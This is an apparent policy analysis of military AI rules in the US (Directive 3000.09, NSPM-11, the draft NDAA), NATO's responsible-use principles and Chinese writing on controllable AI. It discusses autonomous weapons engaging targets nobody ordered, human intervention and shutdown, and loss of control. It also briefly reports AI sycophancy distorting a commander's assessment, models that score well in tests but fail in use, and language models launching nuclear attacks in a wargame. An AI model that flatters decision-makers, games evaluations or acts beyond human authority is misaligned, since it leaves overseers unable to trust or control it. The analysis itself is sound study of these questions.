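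The operator's selection would arguably still hold if the swarm could recognize the individual tanks the commander wanted to destroy, wherever they had gone. But software that identifies a model of tank usually cannot distinguish one tank of that model from another, so in practice the swarm would attack any matching tank it found. Since a model of tank is not a "specific target group", the swarm would now be selecting its own targets, as an autonomous weapon does.

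Under the other reading, the operator selected a formation that no longer exists, so the swarm would have to request new instructions or end the engagement.

A limit on the search area may not be enough. At 30 kilometers an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so by the time the swarm takes off, the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers around the place where the aircraft saw them. That area might contain other enemy units, wrecks from an earlier battle or, if both sides use the same Soviet-designed tank, friendly forces.

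Under the directive, a "fire and forget" missile can count as semi-autonomous even if it finds its target only after launch. Its users must rely on tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Tactics could plausibly achieve this for a short flight toward a compact formation, but not for a search of 314 square kilometers. The missile rule therefore favors the stricter reading, although the directive does not apply it to swarms.

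The brigade's intentions also matter, because a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. If the designers had planned for the swarm to hunt down scattered tanks, it would have an autonomous mode and need senior review. If the brigade improvised this use, it might be using an exempt weapon in a way that requires approval, which commanders are not allowed to do.

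In Just Security's view, a swarm searching for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even within a set area. If the swarm then broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike was responsible. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopter drones struck Russian airfields, was an easier case. Although the drones could continue after losing their radio signal, operators had selected the final target groups on their screens, and parked aircraft are unlikely to scatter in the last few moments.

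Each reading has a military drawback. A swarm that stops when the tanks scatter has failed to work when ordered, and the enemy will learn to scatter. But if the swarm keeps searching for targets, it may carry out an attack that no one ordered.

### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 gave the department until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected within a week of the order, in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He described the directive as the department's core policy for ensuring that the weapons it covers work as intended, stay within a geographic area and allow termination. He questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks of changing it, especially when the president also wanted to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

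Gallego was mainly concerned about friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host US forces. After such an incident, a host country might restrict American use of its bases or airspace. That would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the department had fielded too quickly. Gallego's letter contained six questions, including whether the department had assessed this risk and how regularly it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. The first question also covered AI that only recommends targets, which is probably outside the directive's scope. Gallego requested answers by 26 June.

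Just Security recommended that the department use the rewrite to clarify its definitions rather than start again. The department should state how narrowly a specific target group must be defined, and decide where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action fit in those definitions. As weapons become parts of larger networks, more of the autonomy may lie in such software than in the weapons themselves.

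The deadline passed, and by early December the department had apparently not published a new version of the directive. It was still building an organization to use more of these weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on a department memo of 30 November about a planned command for drones and other uncrewed systems, which should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. The article's milestones include career fields, purchasing powers and a commander, but not a new autonomy directive. This is weak evidence that no rewrite exists, since the department could revise the directive separately or keep a new version from the public.

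### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could put much of the directive into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also turn the directive's review process into law and require:

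- appropriate levels of human judgment, with commanders and operators able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force
- supervision by operators, and ways for them to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- an incident repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses

The draft would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. For other weapons, the draft would bar only lethal force used "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

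Two earlier bills show what the committee might have meant by these terms. The draft mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" as two levels, one for weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail and one for weapons that pose a moderate to high risk. This would give "appropriate" a statutory meaning, but the levels classify weapons by how dangerous they are, not by how much a person has to do.

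The committee also used substantial parts of the Office of Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). That bill requires ways to intervene or terminate only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A missile with no recall link could probably still comply. The bill also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when an enemy jams the system. That would be difficult for a drone, because jamming cuts the link an operator would need.

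The House bill is weaker on this subject. In its statement *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, the advocacy group ARI credits the House draft with updating autonomous weapons policy but criticizes its lack of stronger rules on human oversight and control.

Neither bill has become law, as far as the public record shows in early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that a motion to take up the Senate bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, and that the House passed its bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. The disputes had little to do with AI. According to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), most Democrats opposed the bills because of the war in Iran, and House Republicans attached a contentious voter identification bill to the House bill.

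On 18 September, POGO (2026), a government watchdog, expected the two chambers to start negotiating a joint text soon, perhaps with only the committee's draft from the Senate. The November memo on the new drone command still included a fallback in case Congress did not pass the necessary legislation. The delay is not unusual. The Congressional Research Service calculates that since fiscal 1977, these acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, or in mid-November.

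For now, the senior reviews are only department policy, so the department can remove them by rewriting its own directive, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive them. If the Senate committee's provisions became law, the department could no longer remove the reviews by rewriting the directive.

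## What do NATO's principles add, and whom do they bind?

Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces. The main text for the whole alliance is NATO's AI strategy. The members' defense ministers endorsed it in October 2021, 20 months after the US Defense Department adopted its five principles. The full strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted, but NATO published a summary with six "principles of responsible use". The principles cover every type of AI and are still in effect in December 2026.

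| NATO principle | What NATO and its members committed to | Nearest US principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI complies with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable" | None |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with ways to verify and validate it | Traceable |
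| Reliability | AI has well-defined use cases, and testing and certification within them | Reliable |
| Governability | People can interact with AI appropriately and take steps if it misbehaves | Governable |
| Bias mitigation | Proactive steps to minimize unintended bias, including in data sets | Equitable |

Lawfulness is the only NATO principle without an American counterpart, and it creates no new law. Its phrase "as applicable" lets members disagree about when human rights law applies on a battlefield. NATO's explainability principle goes further than the US text, under which relevant personnel should understand the technology. Under NATO's wording, the crew of the desert drone should arguably be able to find out why it marked a particular tractor as a tank.

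### The reliability and governability clauses

NATO's reliability principle closely follows the American one, but says AI must have "explicit, well-defined use cases" where the US text has "uses". Engineers usually describe a use case by its circumstances as well as its purpose, so NATO's wording suggests slightly more strongly that operating conditions, such as desert terrain or daylight, should be included. However, NATO does not define the term.

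NATO's principle requires testing for "robustness", the word that the American lawyers had removed, while the US principle requires testing for "effectiveness". The tests still cover only the stated use cases, so a drone meant for the desert need not be tested in snow.

NATO also added that testing should include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". Certification matters in an alliance because one member can ask to see another's certificate. But "and/or" means a national procedure is enough, and in 2021 NATO had not started writing a certification standard for AI.

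The governability principle differs more. The US department promises to design AI that can "fulfill" its intended functions, while NATO's members promise to develop and use AI "according to" its intended functions. Because NATO's promise covers use, it also applies to commanders. A unit that used a tank-finding drone to track people would breach NATO's principle even if the drone worked perfectly. However, "according to" is weaker than "fulfill" because it does not clearly rule out a weapon that never fires.

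The call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" is also new. NATO does not define it either, and it does not commit anyone to human control. In an opinion article, *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) notes that NATO's expert bodies have worked with the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects.

NATO's shutdown requirement is weaker than the American one. The US text requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, whereas NATO's requires the ability "to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation". Software that alerts its operator and hands over the decision could comply. A missile that nobody can recall might also comply if its owner can stop firing others of the same type. The looser wording avoids the problem that worried the Defense Innovation Board, but it gives less protection against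 an attack already under way.

### Whom the principles bind

NATO members "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop or consider deploying follows the principles. The commitment covers their own weapons, but it is a political promise, not a treaty. According to NATO's summary, the principles are a "baseline" and do not replace existing national or international obligations. The summary provides for no inspectors or penalties.

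The rules are firmer for the NATO Enterprise, meaning the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. NATO has committed to assessing risk or impact before it deploys AI. The 2022 terms for its AI review board require the people in charge of Enterprise AI projects to periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. The Enterprise must also comply with a certification standard "once issued". Member states "may choose" to use the same tools.

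The more demanding rules therefore apply to the surveillance aircraft and command software that NATO owns or buys, and national forces can ignore them. Since the members own nearly all of the weapons, the rules cover few of the systems most likely to carry out an attack that nobody ordered. Even within NATO, project teams assess their own work.

### The review board and the missing standard

On 13 October 2022, defense ministers agreed to create the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. Each NATO member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board's job is to turn the principles into practical tools without raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

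Its first task was the certification standard. NATO planned a "process standard", which checks how a team works rather than how well its product performs. A team that followed the right steps could presumably earn a certificate for a classifier that makes errors on 10% of contacts in fog. The certificate would still be useful if other members could see from the paperwork whether anyone had tested the classifier in fog.

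NATO began work on the standard on 7 February 2023. It expected to finish by the end of that year and wanted "concrete checks and balances", especially for governability, traceability and reliability. In late November, David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, still expected to meet the deadline, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). But the list of AI policies that a NATO official presented in May 2024 included no finished standard (Nguyen 2024, in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*).

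The board "began to pilot" a Responsible AI assessment and toolkit, according to the secretary general's annual report for 2024 (NATO, 2025). The Defense Department had helped to write a NATO toolkit. Matthew Johnson, who then ran the department's Responsible AI work, said that his team had adapted its own toolkit to NATO's principles. He told Breaking Defense that the NATO version was not public (*Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*).

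The best evidence of what has happened since is the timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, which was updated on 30 November 2026. It lists the start of work on the certification standard but not its completion. It also lists events as small as the opening of a London office, so NATO would probably have included a finished standard. Almost three years after the deadline, either the standard is unfinished or NATO has not announced it.

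### What changed in 2024

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024. NATO again released only a summary, which Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) described as short on detail. The revision kept all six principles and responded to generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. NATO considered it "vital" to use such technologies as soon as possible where applicable.

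For reliability, the main change was a plan for testing across the alliance. NATO wanted to use the test centers affiliated with DIANA, its program for defense start-ups. There were 182 of these centers in 28 countries by March 2024. They should be able to judge whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles, under a variety of technical and operational conditions. Testing the desert drone in snow as well would go beyond what the 2021 reliability principle requires.

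NATO has since moved faster on adopting technology than on certifying it. The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in June 2025, aims to get new products into members' forces within 24 months. It encourages members to "accept risk", but also calls for "NATO standards of approval that build trust". At the same summit, six members agreed to set up a network of test ranges, and the one in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. NATO's timeline gives no results from the campaign and does not link it to the six principles. By late 2026, the alliance had a board, a pilot toolkit and at least one working test range, but no published way to certify that a system is reliable or governable.

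### Why allies need each other's AI to be reliable

Members of an alliance depend not only on their own weapons but also on sensors and software that they neither chose nor tested. NATO wrote its principles partly to support interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to operate together. The 2024 revision calls for interoperability between "all AI systems throughout the Alliance".

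Suppose one country's drone spots a vehicle, a second country's software identifies it and a third country's artillery fires. If each step goes right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole sequence goes right about 86% of the time. If fog reduces the software's accuracy to 80%, that falls to about 72%, even though the other two countries' equipment works as well as before. The artillery crew may see only a symbol on a map and not know about the fog. If the software has mistaken a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, the strike may kill soldiers from a fourth country.

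Common tests would also save work. Johnson argued that if another country certified a model through a process aligned with the American one, "we may not have to run it through our process". If each of NATO's 32 members ran its own 3,000 trials to show that a weapon almost never attacks without orders, they would run 96,000 in total.

NATO already has common tests for ammunition. According to its annual report, they check whether a munition fits the weapon, whether troops can fire it safely again and again, and whether it has the expected effect on an identified target. AI is harder to certify this way. Testers do not need to measure false alarms for a shell, because it does not choose its target. An update can also change software overnight, and a drone that passed its trials in a Latvian forest may fail on a Turkish plateau. Members could safely accept one another's certificates only if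 each certificate stated the software version and the test conditions.

### Allies with different rules

Even if the machines were perfectly reliable, allies could still disagree about who may order an attack. Oktenli describes several allies sharing a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. One ally requires a person to authorize each attack, another allows autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and a third treats the same action as self-defense that needs no specific approval. If the chain runs faster than a commander can decide, a country with stricter rules may learn afterward that it took part in a strike those rules prohibit.

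NATO members have disagreed about lethal autonomous weapons. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected those entirely outside human control and promised to work for an international ban, whereas the US directive allows such weapons after review. The German agreement lapsed when the coalition left office in 2025.

Oktenli proposes that each country state its rules in machine-readable form. The shared system would apply the strictest rule by default and record which rule it used. This would protect cautious members from unwanted involvement, but it could be dangerous in air defense, because if one country insisted on approving every shot, the whole network might respond too slowly to a salvo of missiles. The allies would probably need exceptions for defensive weapons, like those in the US directive's senior review requirement, and would have to agree on them before a crisis.

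British policy is closer to the American position on human involvement but uses different checks. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), Britain adopted five AI principles of its own in 2022 and more detailed rules, JSP 936, in 2024. The ministry wants "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Seventeen defense organizations, including the army, navy and air force, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. Each year, these officers submit statements on how their organizations govern AI, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

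The officers do not test or certify systems themselves. An ally that wants to know whether a British drone works in snow would need the test records, because it would learn little from a statement about how the army manages AI. In October 2025, the ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". It reported that over half of the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and that a minority were not yet using AI.

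### If American policy moves away

European governments had assumed that the United States would stay within the shared principles and that the AI weapons they bought from it would comply, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian research institute. The brief argues that the United States has now "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy, citing NSPM-11 and Hegseth's January memo. The change of tone began earlier. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* notes that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI.

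The brief somewhat overstates the break. NSPM-11 still requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and the United States has not publicly renounced NATO's principles. The 2026 orders mainly weakened the procedures for checking these qualities. NATO also wants to move quickly, and the Estonian institute itself wants Europeans to deploy military AI faster. The principles set no minimum level of performance, so a European buyer could never tell from an American weapon's compliance how often it would make mistakes.

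The loss of procedures could still harm allies. Johnson's case for countries accepting one another's certificates depended on their having similar processes. If the Defense Department now waives or shortens tests, an ally must either run the tests itself, which small countries may not be able to afford, or take the American result on trust. Buyers could demand test evidence in their contracts, though the US government plans to publish its new test methods only "where appropriate".

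Under NSPM-11's rule on suppliers, a European force using the same AI system as US forces might have to wait for US approval before receiving a major safety fix, unless the company kept a separate version for Europe.

Europeans could reduce this dependence by building more of their own AI, but GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO, which puts interoperability first, and the European Union, which prioritizes control over its own technology. Two sets of systems could each meet their own standards and still fail to work together in a crisis.

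NATO decides by consensus, so the United States cannot remove the six principles alone, and the other members cannot force it to follow them. The text may well stay the same while the members' testing diverges further. In that case, a crew that receives a target from another country's AI would need to know which tests the system had passed, and could not learn this from the six principles.

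## What do Chinese military writers mean by controllable AI?

The PLA has published no counterpart to the American or NATO principles, but Chinese officers, engineers and academics have written a great deal about the need for military AI to be "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控). Depending on the writer, the word can mean that an operator can stop the machine, that the machine behaves predictably, that a commander keeps the final decision, or that China owns the technology.

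### Which texts carry weight

In *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, Metcalf (2022) found no public PLA policy on the subject, and apparently none has been published since. The PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, so outsiders must work from other texts. The table lists these texts roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Text | Who stands behind it | What it can show |
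|---|---|---|
| Military strategic guidelines | The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA | China's formal military strategy, but recent versions are secret |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | The PLA's National Defense University | What the PLA teaches its senior officers |
| PLA Daily | The Central Military Commission, as its official newspaper | Positions that the PLA allows into print |
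| Defense ministry statements | Government spokespeople | What China wants the public and other governments to hear |
| Journal articles | Individual officers, engineers and academics | Problems that specialists discuss with one another |
| Glossaries | Universities, sometimes with military members | How some experts define the terms |

PLA Daily prints nothing without authorization, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). Its articles therefore show what the PLA is willing to endorse, though not what individual officers believe. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute made a stronger claim about one September 2025 article on air warfare, saying it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy" (The Washington Times, 2026). However, PLA Daily's columns are not orders, and the paper sometimes prints opposing views side by side.

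The journal articles are harder to interpret because their authors often voice a concern by summarizing Western work. Metcalf explains that recommending policy is the Party's prerogative, so it is safer for an officer to describe Western scholars who worry about accountability for autonomous weapons than to write that the PLA should worry about it. In 2021, for example, two researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published a PLA-funded study of the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons that cited only foreign publications. They concluded that the best current weapon combines humans and machines.

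Chinese authors would probably cite Western research even if they could write freely, because much of the work on this subject is Western. An outsider often can't tell whether a summary of American research is meant as a warning to the PLA or just as a literature review.

### Intelligentized warfare and the 2020 textbook

Chinese military writers describe modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization brought tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatization connects them through sensors and networks. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*, 智能化) builds forces around AI. Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study, reports that by 2024 the PLA had still released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war (Bresnick 2024).

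CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* is an American review of 52 articles that Chinese Party, government and military media published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers did not explicitly define intelligent warfare. They described it as a new stage of warfare that relies on AI and autonomy and combines human and machine intelligence.

In March 2026 a military spokesman at China's legislature for the first time listed intelligentization among the main uses of defense spending, Guo (2026) reported in *国防支出首提“智能化”* ("Defense spending mentions 'intelligentization' for the first time"). The military commentator Zhang Junshe told Guo that the PLA had basically completed mechanization but had only just started on intelligentization.

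The most authoritative public text on the subject is probably the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, which the National Defense University released that August. The university trains commanders at the rank of senior colonel and above. In the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, Joel Wuthnow compares the book with the 2017 edition and describes it as teaching material rather than doctrine. But its writers probably had access to classified strategy. The new edition says that the intelligentized features of "informatized local wars" are increasingly apparent, and most chapters on the armed services now list intelligentization as a requirement.

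Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, says the textbook treats human-machine collaboration as a way to make better decisions faster than the enemy. In Mayer's reading, AI should speed up decisions at the top rather than push them down to machines or junior officers. Mayer also calls intelligentized warfare the textbook's "dominant paradigm", which seems too strong, because the passages that Wuthnow quotes present it as a growing feature of informatized war. Neither Mayer nor Wuthnow cites a passage on when an operator must be able to stop a weapon. The textbook is therefore good evidence that the PLA wants people and machines to work together, but weak evidence about whose decision should prevail when they disagree.

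### Four meanings of one word

The different meanings of "controllable" can come apart, as the drone that looks for tanks in the desert shows:

| Meaning | The drone is controllable if | But it could still |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Its operator can watch it, correct it and stop it | Attack a tractor before the operator notices |
| Safety and predictability | It behaves as its makers expect and resists hacking | Have no off switch |
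| Command authority | A commander decides what it may attack and answers for the result | Misidentify its targets |
| Domestic ownership | China owns and can make its key chips and software | Be unpredictable and impossible to recall |

Chinese writers usually express domestic ownership with the longer phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), or "independent and controllable". The phrase is easy to misread because *zizhu* also means "autonomous", as in "autonomous weapon". A literal translation, "autonomous and controllable", seems to describe how a drone behaves, when the writer may only mean that no foreign government can cut off its supply of chips.

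Some of the writers in Bresnick's study worry about depending on foreign technology. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that companies feared it would be "impossible" to obtain the most advanced technology from developed countries. A few others wanted China to make its own semiconductors. Owning the technology may help with the other kinds of control, since engineers can inspect software for hidden access more easily if they have the source code. But a drone built entirely from Chinese parts can still lack a recall link. NSPM-11's rule against suppliers disabling American military AI responds to a similar fear of dependence.

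Official statements often combine the other meanings. One example is the Ministry of National Defense's statement of 11 March 2026, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, whose title says that people should lead in military uses of AI and prevent *shikong* (失控), or loss of control. Asked about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticized letting AI influence war decisions too much and letting algorithms hold the power of life and death. His comments criticize a rival and set no rule for Chinese weapons, but they would make it more embarrassing for China to field a weapon that openly contradicted them.

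### The Tsinghua glossary

The most careful public definitions come from *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The glossary does not bind the PLA, but four of the 14 members of its working group had military backgrounds: two professors at the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

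CISS defines controllability as building human judgment into the research, development, deployment and use of AI, so that people can "direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene, suspend or terminate" what it does. A human must also bear final responsibility. The definition covers intervention and command authority. It includes the power to switch a system off, which the American definition does not require.

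According to the entry on reliability, AI should work as intended "under various conditions", resist malicious attacks to some degree, and have a fallback if something goes badly wrong. Much of this would count as robustness under NSPM-11. A drone that finds tanks in sunshine but not in fog could be reliable under the American definition if its stated conditions excluded fog, but it probably wouldn't be reliable under the Chinese one.

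In its entry on intelligent weapons, CISS says that people should keep the "necessary capability to intervene" as autonomy increases. The group compiled this entry from the views of Chinese scholars over the past 20 years, according to a note. The entry on autonomous weapons is more permissive and comes from a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. It gives reducing dependence on humans as the main purpose of autonomy, and divides the weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to terminate once activated, so an off switch could be enough to keep it out of that category.

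CISS also explains "meaningful human control", which it notes is a scholars' phrase and not an official military term. CISS takes it to mean that people confirm a weapon's actions at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before the strike. The desert drone would have to show its operator the suspected tank and wait for approval.

But in the entry on "target confirmation", the AI system itself checks the target's identity and confirms that it is a lawful object of attack. Another entry allows people to give an AI system the authority to make decisions within a defined scope, under human supervision. The entries would be consistent if a person gave final approval after the AI's check, but the interim glossary does not require this. The group agreed that people should be able to intervene but did not settle how often they must.

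### What the journal articles worry about

Bresnick's study is the most detailed look at what Chinese specialists tell one another about military AI. He searched China's main academic database for articles from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022 that mentioned AI or machine learning together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. After removing irrelevant results, he read 130 articles in full and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no author affiliation.

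Many of these authors did not trust current AI. They doubted that it could tell combatants from civilians or cope with a battlefield that differed from its training data. They worried about "adversarial samples", which are inputs altered to make a model err, such as a pattern painted on a truck that makes software classify it as a tank. The authors also mentioned the risk of attacks on civilians and friendly forces. Several thought a loss of control could escalate a conflict, and one warned that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely.

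The writers Bresnick reviewed repeatedly raised the lack of explainability. If a commander cannot find out why software recommends an attack, the commander may ignore a good recommendation or accept a bad one. The writers saw this as a military disadvantage as well as a danger, because soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all.

The study cannot show how common these concerns are in the PLA. Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and searching for terms such as "strategic stability" tends to turn up authors who think about escalation. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he also treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. This inference is reasonable, but engineers also recommend improvements to systems that already work well. Some authors would not have known about secret projects, and censorship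 may have removed the bluntest articles.

The articles are also old by the standards of AI. Some criticized AI as unable to reason about abstract ideas, which is no longer true of the best models. The concerns about data, standards and testing depend less on the state of the technology.

### Weak standards and weak testing

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train AI. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even the data that exists can be hard to use. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Other authors pointed out that enemy deception makes data from real battles hard to label correctly. If someone labels a decoy tank as real in the training data, the software learns to attack decoys.

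Several of the Chinese writers Bresnick studied thought that the PLA lacked adequate standards for algorithms, data and intelligent weapons. One article described development in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Others said that engineers were building uncrewed boats and submarines without robust standards. The PLA could therefore have trouble connecting its own systems, as NATO members do with one another's. The lack of standards also weakens testing, because teams that use different data and pass marks cannot compare their results.

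The authors gave several reasons why testing is difficult:

- Nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in a war.
- The tests cost a lot and may themselves be dangerous.
- Experts do not agree on how to measure a system's intelligence.
- A drone that works alone may fail in a swarm, so testers have to try it both ways.

To deal with these problems, they proposed standard data sets for testing AI-guided missiles, better simulations, and dedicated sites for testing uncrewed equipment. They also wanted every supplier, from chip makers to network companies, to test its own products before anyone connected them. Those tests would help find faulty parts, but not the accidents Leveson describes, which arise among parts that work properly. Some of the writers also recommended testing the connected system, which could catch more of these accidents.

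*Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* (Jin and Bao, 2026), published in a Chinese engineering journal in May 2026, argues that traditional methods struggle with the large and varied data from tests of military AI. It proposes using a large language model to help analyze the results, along with techniques for identifying cause and effect. This could help testers find patterns they would otherwise miss, but it would also give them a second AI system to validate. If the language model's analysis missed the tests in which the drone attacked tractors, the drone would look safer than it was.

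PLA Daily has also covered the data problem. Lim counted nine articles that linked AI to training data or data quality in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some warned of models with "high score, low ability", which do well in evaluations and badly in use. Others warned that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. Unlike Bresnick's sample, these articles show that concern about untrustworthy AI is growing in the PLA's own newspaper.

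### Who keeps the right to fire?

PLA Daily's best-known position on AI is that it assists commanders and does not replace them. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that give a human commander the final decision or responsibility. The number of AI articles with such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the increase came from growth in the number of articles that mentioned AI, from 967 to 2,513, and the share with such phrases rose only from about 5% to 6%. Lim counted phrases and did not interpret each article, so the results show that the message has persisted but not how strictly each writer meant it.

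The writers differ on what a commander has to decide. In a 2021 PLA Daily column that Metcalf translated, a contributor named Hong argued that people must control the "right to fire" of intelligentized weapons. This implies human approval for attacks, though not necessarily for each one. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that a second writer, in an article of 31 December 2024, preferred a model in which humans plan and AI executes. A commander could satisfy that model by choosing the place and time of an attack and letting a drone find its own targets. Both writers defend human authority, but the second might accept a weapon that Hong would reject.

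Technical papers also use the phrase "human in the loop" (*ren zai huilu*, 人在回路). *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of large AI models for military use, lists it as a keyword. The survey comes from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission. It covers command and control, among other uses, so the phrase need not refer to someone who approves each shot.

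One argument for human authority concerns responsibility. In 2020 Wu and Qiao wrote in PLA Daily that an intelligent weapon might "short-circuit" because of a design flaw, a software defect or an operator's mistake. Designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would all share the blame, so it might be hard to hold anyone responsible. Later articles in the newspaper argue that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

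Another argument is that people are better at fighting than AI. The PLA scholar Wang Ronghui holds that humans have the initiative and creativity needed to win, according to Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026). The December 2024 article similarly called AI's responses unoriginal. This argument weakens as AI improves, but the argument from responsibility would still apply even if a machine outperformed every general.

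A commander can also lose much of their control while still making the final decision. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that PLA Daily warned in June 2026 of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. If a general who already favors an attack asks an AI system to assess it, the system may distort the assessment to support the attack and leave out better alternatives. The general still gives the order and could switch the system off at any time, but has no reason to because its advice seems sound.

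Metcalf thinks the PLA's central problem is combining autonomous weapons with the Party's absolute control over the military. This may be right, but it is mostly an inference, since he found that none of the articles he studied discussed the Party's role in controlling AI.

### A warning about AI as capable as people

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily devoted a full page to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human. Rong and Hu, who wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), both worked at the National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng had been a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

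Rong and Hu expect AGI to make autonomous weapons faster and harder to defend against. AGI might reduce the miscalculations that lead to war, because it can process intelligence more accurately than people can. But accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident, and if attacking becomes much easier than defending, the best defense may be to strike first. Rong and Hu also think countries will probably deploy immature AGI weapons, since the technology spreads easily and some countries will lag behind others.

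Rong and Hu come close to the problem of unordered engagements when they discuss deterrence. They argue that AGI will deter enemies much less if people refuse to give it the authority to fire, but that giving it this authority entrusts human lives to a machine. They do not resolve this dilemma, but later write that AI "must remain subject to human control". They also doubt that such control will always be possible, citing the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

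The article fits Metcalf's description of how PLA authors raise concerns. Rong and Hu pose many points as questions and rely on foreign authorities, including an American wargaming study in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks". They recommend stronger oversight, but also want the PLA to embrace AGI "boldly" and prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy using it. Hu's standing makes the article hard to dismiss as futurism. But according to the notes with the English translation, it led to no visible follow-up, and PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to more practical matters such as buying and connecting AI systems.

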